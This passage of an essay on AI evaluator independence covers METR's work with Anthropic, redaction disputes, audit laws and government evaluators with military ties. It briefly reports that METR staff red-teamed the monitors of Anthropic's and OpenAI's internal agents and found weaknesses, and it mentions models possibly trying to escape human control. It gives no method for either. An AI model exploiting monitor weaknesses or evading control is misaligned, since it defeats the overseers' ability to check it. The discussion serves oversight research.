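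METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about how METR's relationships with companies affected its work. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, because its work depends on good relationships with them. A careful researcher might omit a weak claim anyway, but METR acknowledged that these relationships also affected its judgement about which redactions to resist.

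METR next worked inside Anthropic. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (in Ukrainian) that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication. It can demand redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

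Five days after that announcement, METR published a review it had begun under earlier terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had relatively little secret material to disclose.

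In November METR published a much deeper assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the kinds of important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic's right to redact covered "any non-public information", much wider than the categories described in October, though the assessment may have begun before those terms applied.

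Better access therefore made METR's conclusion better informed but harder for outsiders to check. Readers had to trust its reading of evidence that METR said had several plausible interpretations.

METR has reached conclusions that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November it agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and later joined a Redwood Research employee in doing the same at OpenAI. They found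 new weaknesses at both companies (METR's *Updates*).

Critics still doubt that METR can restrain a developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a research centre that hosted some of those employees. He argues that if METR were held to the rules for accountants, it might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

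The adverse findings are good evidence against the suspicion that METR simply approves what it sees. They do not resolve Gyges's point about authority, because METR can publish a warning but cannot stop a release. METR's finances give it some protection, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

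Set against the open letter's five conditions, METR's arrangement with Anthropic is much closer to the standard than Accenture's:

| Condition | METR | Accenture, led by Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | No money from AI companies, but free tokens; no veto under the October terms | Anthropic pays; large other business with Anthropic; editorial control not disclosed |
| Several evaluators, free to disagree | One of three that Anthropic named; has published disagreements | One of the same three; right to publish disagreements not disclosed |
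| Transparency | Publishes its own findings and comments on redactions; Anthropic removed much of the evidence in November | Reporting and redaction terms not disclosed |
| Protection from retaliation | Donations do not depend on Anthropic, but future access does | Not disclosed |
| Access like senior staff's | Six people with laptops, offices and internal tools | Access "comparable to an employee's" promised; details not disclosed |

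### Audits required by law

An outside evaluator that needs a company's invitation can lose its access. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). That wording leaves the decision largely to the companies. A law requiring outside assessments would remove some of that discretion.

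Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the law, signed in July 2026, as the first of its kind in an American state. The old rules in Gujarat also guaranteed that audits would happen. If developers can choose and pay their auditors and nobody repeats a sample of the tests, the Illinois audits could still miss serious problems.

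A central fund would bring AI audits closer to the system that worked in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. This funding would fit Anthropic's preference for pooled or government money over direct payment. The Gujarat results suggest that the body should also assign the evaluators and pay for repeat tests, because a common fund alone does not reveal which evaluators are careless or overly friendly.

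AI auditors would also have a harder job than auditors in Gujarat, where a technician can check a soot reading by measuring the chimney again. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that developers make few standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra works for METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and self-interest does not easily explain her argument because it counts against work that METR might sell.

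While the science develops, auditors can still check simpler matters, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether managers received the results and whether the released model had the safeguards described in its safety report. A state auditor would probably struggle to check even these for a model on a classified military network, which federal officials control.

### When the evaluator belongs to the state

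A government can compel a developer to give testers access, pay the testers without charging the developer, and clear them to read secrets. But it also buys AI for its own armed forces, so a public evaluator can be independent of the developer and still belong to the developer's most important client.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and began a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Heidy Khlaaf, responding for the AI Now Institute (2025), welcomed the possibility that the renamed institute would investigate the security risks of military AI. But she warned that superficial checks could clear systems before they were ready, and called for evaluation to be kept separate from partnerships with industry.

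The defence partnership should help the institute study dangers to the ministry itself, such as whether an enemy could extract secret training data from a model. It would be more awkward if the institute found that a system the ministry wanted was unsafe for civilians. Neither the new name nor the partnership is evidence that the institute has softened a finding.

The institute also funds METR. The open letter's prohibitions do not cover this funding, because the institute is not an AI company, but the funding links METR indirectly to a state with military interests. The link is weak because METR discloses the money and has other funders. It would deserve more attention if METR assessed a model for the British armed forces.

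Governments can influence public research without altering its findings. In 2025, employees of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, alleged that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had threatened to withdraw its funding unless it did more defence research. That August its leaders agreed to "step up" work on defence and national security, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). They said they would continue work on health and the environment where it supported the government's missions and the interests of other funders.

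An elected government is entitled to decide what public money should buy, and the Alan Turing Institute already did some defence work. But government pressure may affect which subjects flourish there, as the US Navy's money probably did in oceanography.

State evaluators may also have less access than their official status suggests. Charnock and colleagues note that the British institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that draft European rules would give official evaluators all the access a developer grants its own employees, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The European Commission has less of a conflict of interest than a national government because it does not command an army, although it does fund defence research. Its powers would not cover purely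 military systems, which the AI Act excludes.

The United States has tried to separate military testers from military buyers. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation inside the Defense Department. The office oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The law limits contractors' role in testing their own weapons, and a major programme normally cannot enter full production until the office has reported. The safeguard was designed to work despite secrecy, because the office can, when necessary, give Congress classified findings that the public cannot read.

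The office still depends on the department for its staff. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 46, saying this would remove duplication and save money. Congress kept its legal right to the reports, but fewer people were left to prepare them.
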